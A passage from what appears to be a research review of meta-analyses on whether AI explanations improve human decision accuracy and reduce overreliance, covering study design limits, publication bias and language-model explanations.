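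Reinhard and colleagues' broader review covers 107 papers with experiments on explanations. Trust was one of the most common outcomes measured, but only a few papers measured whether people caught incorrect advice. The results on performance were contradictory. Some researchers found that explanations helped people rely on the AI more appropriately, while others found no improvement or harm, which they attributed to information overload or confirmation bias.

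Two other reviews are about as inconclusive. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) covers 20 papers on explanations. Some explanations raised trust and reliance, while others slowed people down or added to their mental load. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025) gives preliminary results from 229 studies and concludes that nobody can yet say whether explanations work in general.

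### Tasks, participants and missing results

An average across tasks involving dog breeds, beer reviews and medical scans may not describe any of them well. In Haag's comparison of explanations with AI-only support, about half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. Most of this excess came from five unusual results. Without them, the share fell to 15 per cent and the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10. The remaining results therefore show fairly consistently that explanations add little accuracy, at least on the kinds of tasks researchers have chosen.

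Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings, and that participants always had just one task. This leaves out the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency, when several tasks competed for operators' attention. The pooled results could therefore miss much of the overreliance on a busy ward.

The meta-analyses also contain little evidence about cognitive forcing. Participants gave their own answer first in 114 of the 370 results. They had to wait for the advice in only eight results and request it in another eight. None of the meta-analyses estimates how much these designs help.

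Few participants in these studies are professionals. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* notes that researchers often test general users on decisions that would normally require an expert. It is unclear how much this matters, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in 2024, but found in 2026 that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Reinhard and colleagues note that many researchers used mock-ups instead of a working AI. This is less of a drawback for studying overreliance, because a mock-up lets researchers decide when the advice will be wrong.

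Publication bias is also a concern, since disappointing results may never appear if researchers and journals prefer striking ones. A typical sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to look convincing. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in both analyses when they compared people with AI to people alone, so the benefits of 0.64 and 0.53 are probably somewhat too high. Haag found no such pattern for explanations. Researchers may have less reason to hide a disappointing result about explanations, since Bansal and colleagues reported one in what became one of the best-known papers in the field. Comparing small and big studies can't detect faults within a study, though, and Haag's ratings suggest that such faults did inflate the results.

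### Agreement and conflict with single studies

The pooled results match most of the online experiments, in which advice helped people but explaining it added little accuracy. They also match Jabbour and colleagues' study, in which explanations improved clinicians' accuracy only a little.

The maze experiments are harder to reconcile with the meta-analyses, because highlighting a path sharply reduced overreliance on AI in large mazes. Haag's finding that the type of explanation doesn't matter covers only feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, not highlighted paths. Fok and Weld sorted explanations by whether people could use them to verify the AI's answer, which none of the meta-analyses did. If only a few explanations allow this, the average effect across all of them would be close to zero even if those few worked very well. Fok and Weld found such explanations in only five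 of 29 tasks, which suggests that this may have happened.

Haag's three types also leave out the written reasons and cited sources that language models provide. In experiments with those models, reasons made people accept more wrong answers, while evidence without reasons generally did not. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis covers language models, but its result for explanations doesn't separate reasons from evidence, so the average could combine tools that persuade people with tools that let them check answers.
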